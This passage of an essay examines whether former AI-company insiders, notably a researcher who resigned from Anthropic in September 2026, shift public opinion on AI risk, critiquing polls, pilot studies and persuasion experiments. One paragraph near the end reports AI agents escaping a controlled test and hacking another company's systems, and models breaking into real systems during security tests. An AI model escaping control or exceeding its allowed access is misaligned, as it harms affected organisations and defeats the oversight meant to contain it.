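Recruiting people is a separate aim from persuading them that AI could cause a catastrophe, though. Someone may sign a petition because data centres use too much water and remain sure that AI will never threaten humanity. According to the essay, stories about existential risk also increased concern about catastrophe in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments mentioned earlier. A warning can evidently raise concern about existential risk and still attract fewer petition signatures than a message about jobs or pollution. An experiment on former insiders could likewise find that they strengthen belief in the danger without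 producing more signatures, or that they produce more signatures without strengthening belief.

Neither the essay nor the proposal mentions varying the messenger or reports a result on activists as messengers. The essay's closest evidence is a comparison of two campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gained over 1,800 signatures. The essay treats this difference as a real-life repeat of the trial's finding. But marching takes far more effort than signing, and the Pennsylvanians had a specific local project to stop, so the comparison can't show whether PauseAI's activists put people off.

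The trial could have tested messengers on the same participants by putting one of four bylines on each text, assigned at random and independently of the harm. Each byline would have reached about 867 people, enough to detect a messenger effect of 0.13 SD averaged over all the harms. For extinction alone, each byline would have had only about 108 readers, and the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.38 SD. A group that cares specifically about warnings of catastrophe would have to assign more of the sample to that theme.

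### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In Wilson's pilot, 100 participants spent an average of three minutes reading one of four texts about AI risk, then said how it had affected them. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is very easy to shift.

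The design cannot support a conclusion that strong. Participants answered no questions before reading, and no comparison group read something unrelated. The only measure of change was participants' own account of it, and people may report a change that did not happen. Someone who has just read an alarming text can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Someone who was already worried may choose "more concerned" because it is the closest option to "I am concerned". The 79% also counts small increases in concern the same as large ones.

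Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, but this explains little of the result. Even if all twenty reported more concern, so did 59 of the 80 strangers he recruited online (74%). The question participants were asked is a bigger problem.

It would be better to ask readers and non-readers how worried they are now and compare the answers. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, in which 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI risks. Suppose 72% of a control group gave that answer, compared with 62% of people who had read a text. The text would have reduced that share by 10 points, a respectable effect for three minutes' reading, yet 79% of the readers might say it had made them more concerned. The survey did not compare messages or messengers, but its question would have been a useful outcome measure for an experiment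 that did.

Wilson also reports Cohen's *f*, which measures how much the average answers for the four texts differ from each other, relative to the spread of answers within each group. It was 0.228 for concern, which Wilson interprets as a moderate impact of the reading. But *f* doesn't measure that impact, because it would be zero if all four texts had greatly increased concern by the same amount. With four groups of 25, chance alone would typically produce an *f* of about 0.18 even if the texts were equally effective, close to the 0.176 reported for regulation. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant for either concern or regulation.

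One of Wilson's texts appealed to authority by citing a survey of 2,700 AI researchers and an open letter, signed by Musk and Russell, among others, that called for a pause in AI development. The other texts explained how AI systems might pursue harmful goals, compared superintelligence to a more familiar situation, or told a story about gradual loss of control. As in Field's experiment, the source and the argument changed together, so even if the authority text had done clearly better or worse than the others, the test would not have shown whether the source or the argument was responsible.

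Polls can have the same weakness on a much larger scale. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported in September 2026 that almost one in four Britons in an Opinium poll said warnings about AI threatening humanity had led them to use it less or give it up. Opinium's Priya Minhas linked this to recent warnings from people working in the AI industry. If she is right, the poll is evidence of insiders' influence.

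However, the poll shows only what people believe changed their behaviour. Some may have cut back because a chatbot was unhelpful or a subscription expired, then chosen the more serious reason the poll offered. The public had also been hearing from many messengers at once. LBC mentions Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and King Charles in consecutive paragraphs. A Briton who used AI less that month might have been responding to either of them, or to the amount of coverage.

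### Why videos of different speakers are hard to compare

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has tested existing articles and videos about AI. These tests show how people respond to media they might come across, but they are a poor way to compare messengers. Suppose one group watches an interview with a former AI employee and another watches a scientist's lecture. The speakers differ in what they say, how well they say it, how long they take and how they look. The interviewer may also be sympathetic or hostile. If the former employee's viewers end up more worried, any of these factors could be the reason.

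Recruiting more viewers doesn't solve this. It gives a more precise estimate of the difference between those two videos, which is of little use to anyone except the people in them. To learn about types of speaker, researchers need several videos of each type. The standard error of the messenger effect is then roughly

√(2 × (*v*²/*k* + *s*²/*n*))

where *v* is how much videos by the same type of speaker vary in their effect, *k* is the number of videos per type, *s* is the SD of individual answers and *n* is the number of viewers per type. Extra viewers shrink only the second term.

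If videos by the same type of speaker vary in persuasiveness by 0.1 SD, a study with one video per type has a standard error of at least 0.14 SD, even with a million viewers. Detecting a messenger effect of 0.1 SD would take about 16 videos of each type. Researchers could instead give several speakers the same script, but this would leave out the insiders' own testimony. Seismic's comparison of themes has the same problem, since three messages per theme are a small sample of what a campaign could say about jobs or extinction.

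### Tests that campaigns keep private

Campaigns don't have to publish what they learn, and the tests they describe publicly are mostly about wording and policy. Safe to Say, a service that drafts messages for AI campaigners, bases its advice on the Seismic and Social Change Lab tests and several others. In February 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, showed 1,004 likely voters opposing pro-safety and pro-innovation statements, and the safety statements won by a factor of five to seven on every question. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 3,969 likely voters about AI safety testing the same month. Neither poll's description mentions a comparison of messengers.

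Safe to Say also runs what it calls stress tests on draft messages, in which 17 models simulate the reactions of journalists, policymakers' staff and members of the public. These tests may catch a confusing slogan, but they cannot show whether former employees persuade people, because the simulated audience can only reflect the assumptions of its designers and the underlying research.

The service warns that a single word can lower support by 9 to 20 points, and recommends "standards" over stronger terms. Its evidence comes from research on climate communication, so the figure may not hold for AI. But if wording matters even half that much, campaigns could easily credit the messenger for an effect of the wording. For example, an advertisement in which a former employee asks for "safety standards" might win more support than one in which an activist demands "regulation", even if the audience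 didn't care who was speaking.

The organizations most able to run large tests have reasons to keep the results private. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes the fund. A campaign that published which messengers worked best would give its opponents useful information.

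Published results may not be representative of all the tests that were run. A campaign that features former employees may be more willing to announce that they are persuasive than that they made no difference, and a consultancy may publish the test that makes its services look most valuable. Seismic's test supports the strategy that its paper recommends, and Trippenbach and colleagues do not mention preregistering it. The ranking could still be correct, but another group with a disappointing result might not have published it. The Social Change Lab trial was preregistered, according to the essay, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome unnoticed.

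Even an honest group can exaggerate a messenger's effect by reporting only its best result. Suppose a campaign tests ten equally persuasive messengers with 500 people each, using a yes/no question that divides people evenly. The top-scoring messenger will beat the average by about 3.4 percentage points through luck alone. If the campaign publishes only that result, readers will see a plausible messenger effect where none exists. Testing the winner again on new people would usually expose the mistake, because the same messenger is unlikely to be as lucky twice.

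*Messages, frames and messengers* says that people who communicate about AI safety are largely guessing and have no shared, trusted place to find evidence. It points to Britain Talks Climate as an alternative. That project divides the British public into seven groups by their values, studies whom each group trusts to talk about climate change, and shares the results for free. A similar project on AI would make it easier to choose messengers to test, but it would still need experiments to find out whether the trusted ones change minds. It would also have to include failed tests, or it would repeat the bias of the groups that contributed to it.

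## Polls on trust in messengers and the resignation of September 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans whom they trust on AI, so campaigners have some idea which messengers are popular. These polls record only stated trust. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published a warning that spread around the world. Several pollsters measured opinion on AI in the months before and the weeks after, which gave a chance to see whether a messenger had moved opinion.

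### Whom people say they trust

The poll closest to the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose pollster asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists among the trusted sources. One in five respondents trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a combined figure of 69% for the researchers and international bodies, and puts AI companies and their leaders well below them.

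Neither account mentions former employees of AI companies as a possible answer. Company executives and engineers appear to share a single answer, so the poll can't show whether people trust one group more than the other. A respondent who admired someone like Coxon might have chosen non-profit researchers, since some former employees become non-profit researchers, or chosen nobody.

The answers also varied with how much people knew about AI. Those who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do were as likely to trust executives and engineers as university researchers. Of those who scored highest, 26% trusted no one.

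More surprisingly, 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted no one to guide them on it, compared with about 20% of American adults overall. Events may have worried them more than any speaker did, or their worry may have made them suspicious of everyone in the field.

Anthropic ran a much larger survey in November and December 2025, with 51,993 Americans recruited through YouGov. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* gives 43% for independent experts. Some people would count a researcher who has just quit an AI company as an independent expert, while others would still see them as part of the company. Stated trust in former insiders could therefore be almost anywhere between 15% and 43%,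 or outside that range.

Individual executives also poll badly. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most distrusted all nine executives on the list, according to Wilkins' *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) and Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. In May, the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient had asked 1,566 registered voters for their views of eight executives. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings, the positive share minus the negative share.

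| Executive | Young adults who don't trust him on AI (August) | Net rating among voters (May) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 65% | −3 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 69% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 71% | −66 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | about 76% | −33 |

Amodei comes last of these four among young adults but second among voters. Differences in age and question format may both explain some of this. The "trust" and "don't trust" shares for Nadella add up to 100%, so the young adults apparently had no option to say they had never heard of him. Someone who doesn't know an executive will probably choose "don't trust". In a net rating, people with no opinion count on neither side, which keeps a little-known executive close to zero. Amodei may be less disliked than Altman among voters only because fewer of them know who he is.

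### Why a trust ranking doesn't measure persuasion

None of these questions measures whether people would believe a warning. The young adults judged whether executives would act responsibly, and YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) is even broader. Someone could think Altman is irresponsible and, for that reason, believe him when he says his own product is dangerous.

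A persuasive messenger also needs listeners who don't already agree. Suppose 60% of the public trusts university scientists, but two-thirds of those people already think AI could cause a catastrophe. That leaves 20% of the public who trust scientists and could still change their minds. If 30% trusts former AI employees and a third of that group is already worried, that also leaves 20%. Both messengers would then have the same number of people left to persuade, even though twice as many people trust the scientists.

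Respondents in a trust poll also rate a type of person before hearing any argument. Once they hear one, it may matter far more than who makes it, as it did for beliefs about the environment in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues.

### What audiences heard from Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that people building AI really believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that the post drew more than 170 million views and that Coxon gave interviews on CNN, CBS and Fox News.

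He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity starts to vest after six, so he left with no Anthropic equity, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He was claiming to have no financial stake in the company, not to be speaking against his own financial interest. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he also said the money had barely affected his decision.

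Coxon's loss of equity probably explains little of the warning's initial spread. Mills presented it as a scoop, based on an interview the day after the resignation, and the post already had more than 115 million views when the story appeared. Many early readers must have known that Coxon had quit but not that he had given up equity, though they may have guessed that he had given something up by leaving.

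Others in the industry quickly backed him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the support of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance at 70% if governments and companies did nothing to reduce the risk. Neither man had resigned, so someone who became more worried that week might have been responding to employees who had given up nothing.

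Few readers on X would have known whether Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", was a current or former Anthropic employee. Lichtenberg counts him among the company's researchers, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Benton had left in late August for METR, an AI research organization.

### The dispute over his independence

Critics soon questioned whether Coxon was the lone employee he seemed to be. According to *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from the conservative site Townhall, he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months. If so, he was more than four months from vesting instead of two. But he would still have left without Anthropic equity and had about three years of experience inside AI companies.

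Townhall also pointed out that three prominent advocates of AI safety reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes, and that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a philanthropic organization of Dustin Moskovitz. According to Townhall, Moskovitz funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what Coxon had said. An investor in Anthropic would seem to have little reason to want an employee to call it reckless, but some critics think the biggest companies want strict regulation because it would hold back their rivals.

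Asianet Newsable later reported that two people had told the technology publication Pirate Wires that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm with clients in AI safety, had worked with Coxon on his media appearances. Pirate Wires also saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. When a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on going public, he replied, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

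In the Hindustan Times profile, Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. He could have accepted help with interviews only after deciding, but in that case his answer on Fox News was incomplete. Having a publicist doesn't make his warning less sincere, but the reports may have changed how their readers saw him. On 8 September, people heard about an unknown researcher who had quit his job, whereas anyone who first learned of him from Townhall read about an activist with wealthy backers.

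### Opinion before and after the resignation

Polls from before and after 8 September might show whether Coxon's warning changed many minds. Jain (2026) reported a poll from the start of the summer for the magazine The Argument, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives Reuters/Ipsos figures for August and September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico.

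| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August | Americans | 36% thought AI was having a negative impact on society |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
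| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society |

The two Reuters/Ipsos readings make the best comparison, because the same pollster asked about the same thing a few weeks apart. The share seeing a negative impact rose by 3 points, to its highest level since the question first ran in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. The margin for a change between two polls is larger, because both contain random error:

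margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If the August poll was about as precise, the margin of error on the change is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so the change in opinion could have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The record high adds little evidence, because in a series of, say, six readings with no real trend, the latest is the highest one time in six.

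Coxon may still have had an effect. With samples of this size, opinion would have to shift by about 6 points for the two polls to have a good chance of detecting it. If only half of Americans had noticed his warning by 20 September, those who had would need to move by 12 points on average to produce that shift. The question was also about AI's impact on society so far, while Coxon was warning about what AI could do by the end of the decade. Someone could believe his whole warning and still think the impact so far has been mixed. About half of the September respondents chose neither "negative" nor "positive".

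The questions on extinction fit the warning much better, but they don't match each other. The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, while Public First asked adults to choose among levels of risk, so comparing the polls requires deciding which levels count as "likely". Belief that extinction was likely fell from 27% to 17% over the summer if only "almost certainly" counts, but rose to 37% if "significant" risk counts too, and to 63% if "moderate" risk is also included. All of these changes are far larger than sampling error, which would be less than 3 points for samples this big, but we can't tell from them whether anyone changed their mind.

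The headline figure in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), published on 2 October, isn't directly comparable with the 27% from the start of the summer, because many people fear things that they don't consider likely. Comparing the two would make the change look even more dramatic, as if fear of extinction had nearly tripled after Coxon resigned.

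The wording of a question affects whether the political parties seem to disagree. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious on 18–21 September. A few days earlier, Public First found that 17% of both left and right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from 16–18 September, concluded that views of AI didn't closely follow party. A campaigner would need earlier answers to the same question before concluding from Public First's result that Coxon had persuaded both sides equally, or from YouGov's that he had failed with Republicans.

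YouGov has asked about extinction for several years. According to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% more recently. In between, in March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of all adults were concerned, according to the Future of Life Institute. This concern can evidently fall as well as rise, and can grow on one side of politics while staying flat on the other. Comparing 2023 with late 2026 would therefore attribute to Coxon years of change that he did not cause.

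Coxon worked for American companies and appeared on American television, but without an earlier round of Public First's six-country survey, researchers can't check whether opinion moved further in the United States than elsewhere. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian-language IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The American figure was 17%, so the other five must have averaged about 11%, but Americans may have been more pessimistic before September too. Their support for pausing AI development was typical, at 48% in a range from 45% to 51%.

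### Why the polls cannot isolate the messenger

Even with better polls, it would be hard to separate Coxon's influence on public opinion from that of other events. During the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during security tests. Any of these could have made people more worried about AI even if Coxon had said nothing.

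Days after the resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The executives, whom most young adults said they distrusted, may therefore have reached more Americans than Coxon did.

Coxon may have helped bring those calls about. The Hindustan Times profile describes rival AI leaders coming together within days of his warning, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. If the resignation pushed executives to speak and the executives then worried the public, Coxon influenced opinion indirectly, and he might have done so even if nobody found him persuasive. An experiment that changed only the name on his warning would not measure that influence.

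Earlier insiders had given similar warnings when they resigned, but to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. All three men were former insiders, so insider status alone can't explain the difference. Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers who resigned over safety and had presumably kept their stock, which might suggest that Coxon's sacrifice drew the larger audience.

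However, the warnings themselves were quite different. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other dangers. Coxon said AI could kill everyone within a few years, which is simpler and more frightening than either.

Timing is another possible explanation. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans came to oppose data centres only in February and March 2026, so Coxon spoke to a public that was already angry with the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can depend on something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread false warnings as well as true ones, so 170 million views are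 poor evidence that people found Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma. The count also includes people who scrolled past or didn't believe him.

To find out whether Coxon's sacrifice mattered, a pollster would have to compare people who knew about the equity with people who knew only that he had quit. The equity story came out a day after the resignation, which might make this comparison easier, but Coxon's colleagues endorsed him and he began his television interviews at about the same time. People who learned about the equity had probably also followed the story more closely than those who had only seen the original post.

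### Polls about Coxon himself

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they had heard of Coxon, believed him or knew what he had given up. Pollsters asked about his claim instead. Two days after the resignation, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether such an outcome was realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to "a series of warnings" that week, but neither it nor the Opinium poll on Britons cutting back on AI singles out his.

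A poll about Coxon would show how many people knew about the equity, and so how many his sacrifice could have influenced. It would be harder to learn whether he had persuaded them. If 60% of those who had heard of him feared extinction, compared with 40% of everyone else, the gap might have existed before he resigned, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. A pollster who had interviewed the same people in August could check whether fear grew more among those who later heard of him. Even then, those people would probably have heard from Hubinger and Amodei too.

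## Speakers who argue against their own interest

Much of the dispute over Coxon was about his motives. Psychologists have long suspected that motives affect persuasion, and that people more readily believe a speaker whose words could harm his own interests. In the standard example, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a criminal argue for or against stronger law enforcement. According to the persuasion chapter of Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, he was very persuasive when he argued for it.

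This is a very clear case of a speaker arguing against his own interest. Everybody knows what a criminal should want from the police, and it is hard to think of a hidden benefit to him in asking for the opposite. He also starts with low prestige, as the paper's title, *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, indicates. Someone from an AI company who warns about AI starts with more prestige and has less obvious interests.

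### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) proposed an explanation for why the unexpected position helps. Wood (1978) describes their experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main company could clean up its waste quickly, at some financial risk, or gradually, at the risk of ruining a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech favouring the environmental side. Participants learned that he had past ties to either industry or environmental interests. His audience in the story was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businesspeople who relied on tourism.

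The lawyer's past could lead participants to suspect a knowledge bias, meaning a one-sided view of the facts. When a lawyer with environmental ties argued for the river, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had biased his view. He persuaded them less than a lawyer with industrial ties did. The lawyer's audience could lead participants to suspect a reporting bias, meaning an unwillingness to say what he knew. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted both his sincerity and his conclusion.

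In this account, listeners look for the reason a speaker took his position. If his history or his audience explains it, they have no need to suppose that the facts led him to it. If neither does, the most plausible remaining explanation is that he is describing the world accurately.

A researcher who gives up equity before warning about AI may convince listeners that she is sincere, which addresses suspicions of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias. Listeners can still think that years among colleagues who talk about doom have distorted her judgement.

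It is hard to say whether an AI executive who warns about AI is arguing against his own interest. Investors and customers presumably want reassurance, so a warning looks candid, unless the listener thinks fear attracts investment. His knowledge could also bias him in either direction. People might expect someone who has spent his career building AI to underrate its dangers, so a warning would surprise them. But they might equally expect him to overrate its power, and therefore to say things like "it could overpower humanity".

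Researchers who still work at AI companies fit the theory best. Their employers can fire them, so most people would expect them to keep quiet. When Evan Hubinger criticized Anthropic's lack of a plan, he spoke against the interests of his employer, much as the lawyer did when he spoke up for the river in front of company workers.

A researcher who has resigned has less reason to hold back, so listeners can worry less about what she is leaving out, but her warning is less surprising for the same reason. They may also consider who her new audience is. Townhall's article on Coxon, which linked him to AI safety campaigners and a funder, gave readers grounds to suspect both biases, since he might have formed his view of AI among campaigners and might be expressing it to please them. On this theory, a former insider has no clear advantage over a serving one and may be at a disadvantage.

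### A large effect on perceived bias and a small one on opinion

Wood ran a follow-up in which 288 female psychology students read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, Jim strongly supported or strongly opposed unlimited free speech. In the second, he disagreed with the reader about restricting pornography on campus. Readers would expect a strong supporter of free speech to oppose restrictions, so he defied expectations if he favored them. A control group learned nothing about his views on free speech.

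Another 79 students, who never saw the second interview, estimated on a 15-point scale how likely Jim was to take each position. They gave the expected position 12.0 and the unexpected one 4.1. Students who read the second interview judged Jim less biased when he took the unexpected position, but no more sincere, as the theory predicts for knowledge bias.

Opinions on pornography changed much less. The difference among the three groups was only marginally significant (*F*(2, 276) = 2.57, *p* ≈ 0.08). Wood notes that a one-tailed test would bring the *p*-value under 5%, but it is hard to see what that means for an overall comparison of three groups, which has no single direction. She concludes that the unexpected position was more persuasive, though one sentence in her results says the reverse, apparently by mistake. Neither version of Jim differed significantly from the control, so we can't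 tell from the experiment whether surprise helped him or predictability hurt him.

With about 96 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference was around 0.4 SD, so a modest advantage for the unexpected speaker could easily have gone undetected. Still, Jim's background had a large effect on why readers thought he took his position, a smaller one on how biased he seemed, and the smallest on what they came to believe.

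Readers whom Jim surprised also remembered fewer of his arguments than the control group did. Wood suggests that they decided he was unbiased and then paid less attention to what he said. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite on topics that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects. If AI risk seems remote to most people, they might quickly agree with a surprising messenger while understanding little of the argument, and their agreement may not last.

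Wood had also expected surprise to stop helping a speaker persuade readers whose own position was too far from his, because they would rather suspect him than accept that the facts had led him to his view. She found no such limit, but her extreme message said only that the campus definitely should or definitely shouldn't allow pornography. A warning of human extinction is much harder to accept, so her result is only weak evidence of how readers would respond to one.

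Not all of the older literature is favourable either. Wood cites nine works, the earliest from 1942, in which speakers generally did better when they defied expectations. She also names two, by Koeske and Crano (1968) and McPeek and Gross (1975), that did not always find the predicted effects. In Koeske and Crano's experiment, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one about whom people had no expectations. As Wood says, some experimenters may have failed to create the expectations they intended. But few of them measured expectations, so almost any disappointing result could be explained this way.

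### Politicians who contradict their own side

More recent experiments have used political parties, because voters can usually predict what a party's politicians will say. Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* reports a May 2010 test of ways to correct the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" and push elderly patients towards euthanasia. One group of American adults read nothing, another read only the rumour, and a third read the rumour followed by a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents retired people. Two more groups read the rumour and the correction, then a quotation from a politician who rejected the rumour. For one group the politician was a Democrat, whose party had passed the reform, and for the other a Republican, whose party had opposed it.

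The table gives the share of each group who rejected the euthanasia rumour. "Attentive" participants passed two checks on whether they were following the survey's instructions.

| What participants read | Everyone (1,596 people) | Attentive participants (876) | Attentive participants about a week later (696) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
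| The same, plus a Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |

Among all participants, the Republican's correction did 1 point better than the non-partisan one and 4 points better than the Democrat's. Neither difference is statistically significant. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error on each difference is nearly 8 points, so the Republican may have a useful advantage or none.

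Among attentive respondents, his lead over both alternatives was 9 points, a large gap but again not significant at the 5% level. Berinsky puts more weight on this group because the speaker's party appeared only at the end of the story, where skimmers would miss it. That is reasonable for testing the theory, but someone scrolling past a warning about AI probably has more in common with the full sample. After a week, the differences among the five groups were no longer significant, even among attentive respondents.

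In a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Berinsky wrote that Republicans and Democrats alike were far more likely to reject the rumour when a Republican called it false. That is true relative to people who read only the rumour. But isolating the messenger's effect requires a comparison with people who read the non-partisan correction, and the full sample shows hardly any difference between those two groups.

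He also asked whether participants supported the reform, and here the messengers did differ. Among attentive participants, 48% of those who read the Republican's quotation supported it, compared with 37% of those who read the Democrat's, a significant gap. But support was 46% after the non-partisan correction, so most of that gap came from the Democrat lowering support. On the rumour itself, by contrast, the Democrat made no difference and the Republican seemed to help. If the experiment had compared only the two politicians, both results would have appeared to come from the Republican.

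Political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs reported stronger results on climate change in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). They recruited 1,338 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and showed them an article in which a Republican politician cast doubt on climate science. One group read only the article. The others also read an almost identically worded correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

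Republicans and independents responded best to the Republican correction. Its advantage over the scientists' version was greatest in views of how serious climate change is, where its effect was up to 15% larger. However, that figure is the largest of several comparisons. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so each version had fewer than 70, and detecting a difference of 0.48 SD takes about 70 per version.

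UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* extends the finding to participants as a whole, but the groups happened to differ in party makeup. Democrats made up 47% of the people who read the Republican correction and between 36% and 39% of the other groups. Democrats accept climate science more readily, so unless the analysis adjusts for party, the first group's average would be higher even if the source had no effect. Comparisons within each party avoid this problem.

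A pilot with 970 people had more mixed results. On a ten-point scale, belief that climate change is happening averaged 8.48 after a correction from a scientific source and 8.36 after one from a Republican source. Belief in human causes averaged 7.61 and 7.31. Republican participants averaged higher on both questions after the Republican correction, but the two groups included only 46 and 64 Republicans, so the differences could be due to chance. The pilot used different quotations for each source, so its results may also reflect the wording.

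### Surprise, cost and other explanations

Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who accept climate science persuade people because the position is rare and may hurt them politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Nobody in the experiment read about any political harm, and many participants had probably never heard of Inglis.

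Trust in one's own party is an alternative explanation, but it can't fully explain the result, because Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a Republican correction than after a Democratic one. Another is that readers infer that the matter must be fairly settled if even a Republican accepts it. They could infer this whether or not he suffered for saying so.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, give some reason to think that speakers don't have to sacrifice anything to be more persuasive. They attributed messages about climate change to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists, and found that both the Republicans and the military could make the appeal more effective. A general who talks about climate change may surprise people, but he doesn't obviously lose anything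 by doing so. He may also just be popular with people who distrust scientists.

Both the climate and the health-care experiments tested replies to a false claim. In each, a Republican contradicted members of his own party, often on the same page. A former AI researcher who warns of catastrophe usually isn't replying to anyone, so readers have to make the contrast with the industry's position themselves. The closest equivalent would be an article in which an AI company says its systems are safe and one of its own employees disagrees in the next paragraph.

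Speaking against interest can also benefit the speaker. In three experiments on political messages, participants rated a candidate who praised an opponent as more trustworthy than one who attacked the opponent or praised himself, whichever party he belonged to. They were also more willing to consider voting for the one who praised his opponent. But a candidate who wins votes this way hasn't acted against his interest. Voters who realized this might trust him less, and AI executives face the same difficulty.

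### When a warning sounds like advertising

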